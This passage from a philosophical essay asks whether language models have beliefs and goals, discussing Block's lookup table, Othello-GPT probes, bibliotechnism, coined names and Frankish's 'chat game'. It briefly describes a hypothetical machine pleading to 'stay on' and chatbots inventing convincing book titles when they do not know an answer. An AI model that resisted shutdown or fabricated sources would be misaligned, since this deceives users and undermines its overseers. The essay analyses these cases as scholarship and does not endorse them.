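One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the user had only 20 sensible things to say at each of 50 turns, there would be 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, conversations to store, roughly a million billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett emphasized this kind of explosion in the number of possible conversations. Anything that can actually converse for an hour must work out its replies from something far more compact. But Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to that claim. The reply shows only that sensible conversation is good evidence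 about what is inside a system, which a representationalist could accept.

An interpretationist could also accept that the table has goals. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description of the data, and "it wants to stay on" shortens the description of the replies however the machine stores them. This position is consistent, but few people who hear how the machine works will find it easy to believe.

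A better reply is to attribute the goals to the programmers, as Keeling and Street attribute the Queen's to Roberta. To write the machine's lines, the programmers had to imagine someone who wanted to survive. Their intentions predict the replies as well as goals attributed to the machine would, and also explain why the pleading stops mid-argument when the hour runs out. The same reply can also apply to Stich's remote-controlled puppets, with the Martians as the programmers. Lederman and Mahowald's definition of interpretationism supports this reply, because it is based on how well attitudes *explain* behaviour, and the programmers' attitudes explain it better.

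This reply doesn't work for a table that arose by pure chance, since there are no programmers to credit. An interpretationist would then have to either say that the table has goals or add a requirement about how a system works inside. It isn't clear how much weight to give our intuitions about anything so improbable.

### What has to be inside

Goldstein and Levinstein require internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They count a language model's internal activity as representing something if it meets conditions that philosophers have drawn from several theories. The activity should carry information about the thing and affect what the model does. The model's reasoning with it should follow familiar patterns, and its structure should match the structure of what it represents. The activity should also have arisen through selection, which training provides.

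Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. A probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%.

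Block's table would meet some of these conditions. Each of its stored lines follows exactly one sequence of earlier lines, so the machine's place in the table carries complete information about an Othello game and determines the next reply. But no part of that place stands for a particular square. If someone numbered the places at random and trained a probe on some of them, the probe couldn't work out the board for the others. The condition about structure is therefore the most useful for ruling the table out, and the condition about information hardly helps.

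Real language models are not tables of this kind. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each hold about 10¹² bits, far too few to store 10⁶⁵ conversations. The models could still rely on many shallow shortcuts that together fall well short of a picture of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this objection, concluding that there is quite strong evidence that language models have robust internal representations.

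They are much less sure about action. A model's outputs have to be stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives an example of the disposition required. An artificial agent that wants to hold a Valentine's Day party should tend to do whatever would make the party a success, given what it has observed. The paper notes that interpretationists and some dispositionalists largely agree on this test.

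Dennett would reverse the order of Goldstein and Levinstein's two requirements. In *True Believers*, he said that people first find that the intentional stance works on a thing and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, rather than finding representations first and concluding from them that it has beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* similarly counts a state's connection to action, along with the information it carries, as part of what would make it a belief. This seems right, because a map that played no part in anything the model did would hardly count as its belief. The probe that Arghal and colleagues used on their gridworld model may have found such a map. Even so, looking inside a system can show whether the goals come from the system or from someone who wrote its lines, which prediction does not show.

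### Names for new things

Block credited the table's replies to its programmers, and some people similarly credit a chatbot's replies to those who wrote its training text. On this view, which Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, a language model is more like a library or a printing press than an author, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Lederman and Mahowald first show that this view can explain more than one might expect. If a photocopier copies a page of a biography by accident, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it comes from a word that somebody used to refer to him. They call this derivative meaning. A program that picked words at random from a library might also produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by luck, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. If a program instead takes real sentences and swaps the names,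 it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably keeps the original's grammar. Much of the new text that language models write could get its meaning in a similar way.

Names that a model coins for new things are harder to explain. Suppose a coding chatbot writes a small program, names it Tallowpatch, and later warns that Tallowpatch can't open empty files. Nobody in the training data used this name for this program, so the name can't get its reference from there. If introducing a name requires intentions, either the chatbot has intentions or someone else introduced the name. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can easily answer that the chatbot intended the name to refer to the program, because attributing that intention explains what it writes.

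The user is the most obvious other person who could make the name refer to the program, since reading it that way might be enough. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes a position in between, arguing that language models use words meaningfully but can't start a practice of using a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires certain intentions but deny that chatbots could plausibly have them, and conclude that chatbot output has no literal meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, which doesn't require the chatbot to intend anything.

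For an interpretationist, the argument depends on how much attributing the intention helps to predict what the chatbot will say. A rule such as "go on using names that have already appeared" is enough to predict that the chatbot will write "Tallowpatch" again, but not that it will say something new and true about that program, such as that it fails on empty files. An experimenter could have a chatbot name two similar programs and then ask about faults that only one of them has. If the chatbot reliably matched each fault to the right program, that would be better evidence of the intention than its reuse of the names alone.

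### Answering questions and wanting to

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that philosophers demand too much before attributing a mind to a chatbot. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of the argument, chatbots have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

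Cappelen and Dever reject the common objection that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". Predicting words doesn't rule out having goals, just as being made of dyed cotton and linen doesn't stop a bill from being worth a hundred dollars. They also point out that nobody has shown that next-word prediction explains everything a chatbot does. The description is a poor baseline too, because an observer who knows only that the model predicts the next word can't work out what that word will be without running the model. Assuming that it is trying to answer the question correctly narrows the options.

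They also object to treating bad performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and cry over imaginary friends, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. An interpretationist can agree, as with the lemonade seller, as long as the answers are orderly enough that attributing beliefs and desires helps predict them.

Block's table is a problem for an argument that starts from observation, because anyone talking to it would observe the same things as when talking to a chatbot. People would say that the table understood the question about France until they learned how it worked, and many would then take it back. Cappelen and Dever could say that these people were right the first time, or they need to explain why learning how a machine works can overturn the observation for the table but not for the chatbot. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy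 of Language Models*, trace disputes like this to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so more examples of what chatbots can do may not resolve them.

The philosopher Keith Frankish raises a problem for people who like the intentional stance. Treating a chatbot as if it wanted to tell us things is useful, because we can then predict that it will answer our questions. But it is implausible that the chatbot wants this, since it doesn't seem to care whether anyone learns anything. A strict interpretationist can't simply accept both claims. On their view, if the desire to inform predicts and explains the chatbot's behaviour better than any rival does, then the chatbot has that desire, even if this sounds odd.

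The worry is more serious if there is a better rival explanation. Frankish has suggested that chatbots only want to make good moves in what he calls the chat game. Often this predicts the same reply as a desire to inform, because a true answer is usually a good move. The predictions differ when the chatbot doesn't know the answer. A chatbot that wants to inform the user should say that it doesn't know, while one that only wants its reply to fit the conversation may invent a convincing book title, as chatbots sometimes have. An experimenter could first write down what counts as a good move, then ask for sources on obscure subjects and score the two predictions.
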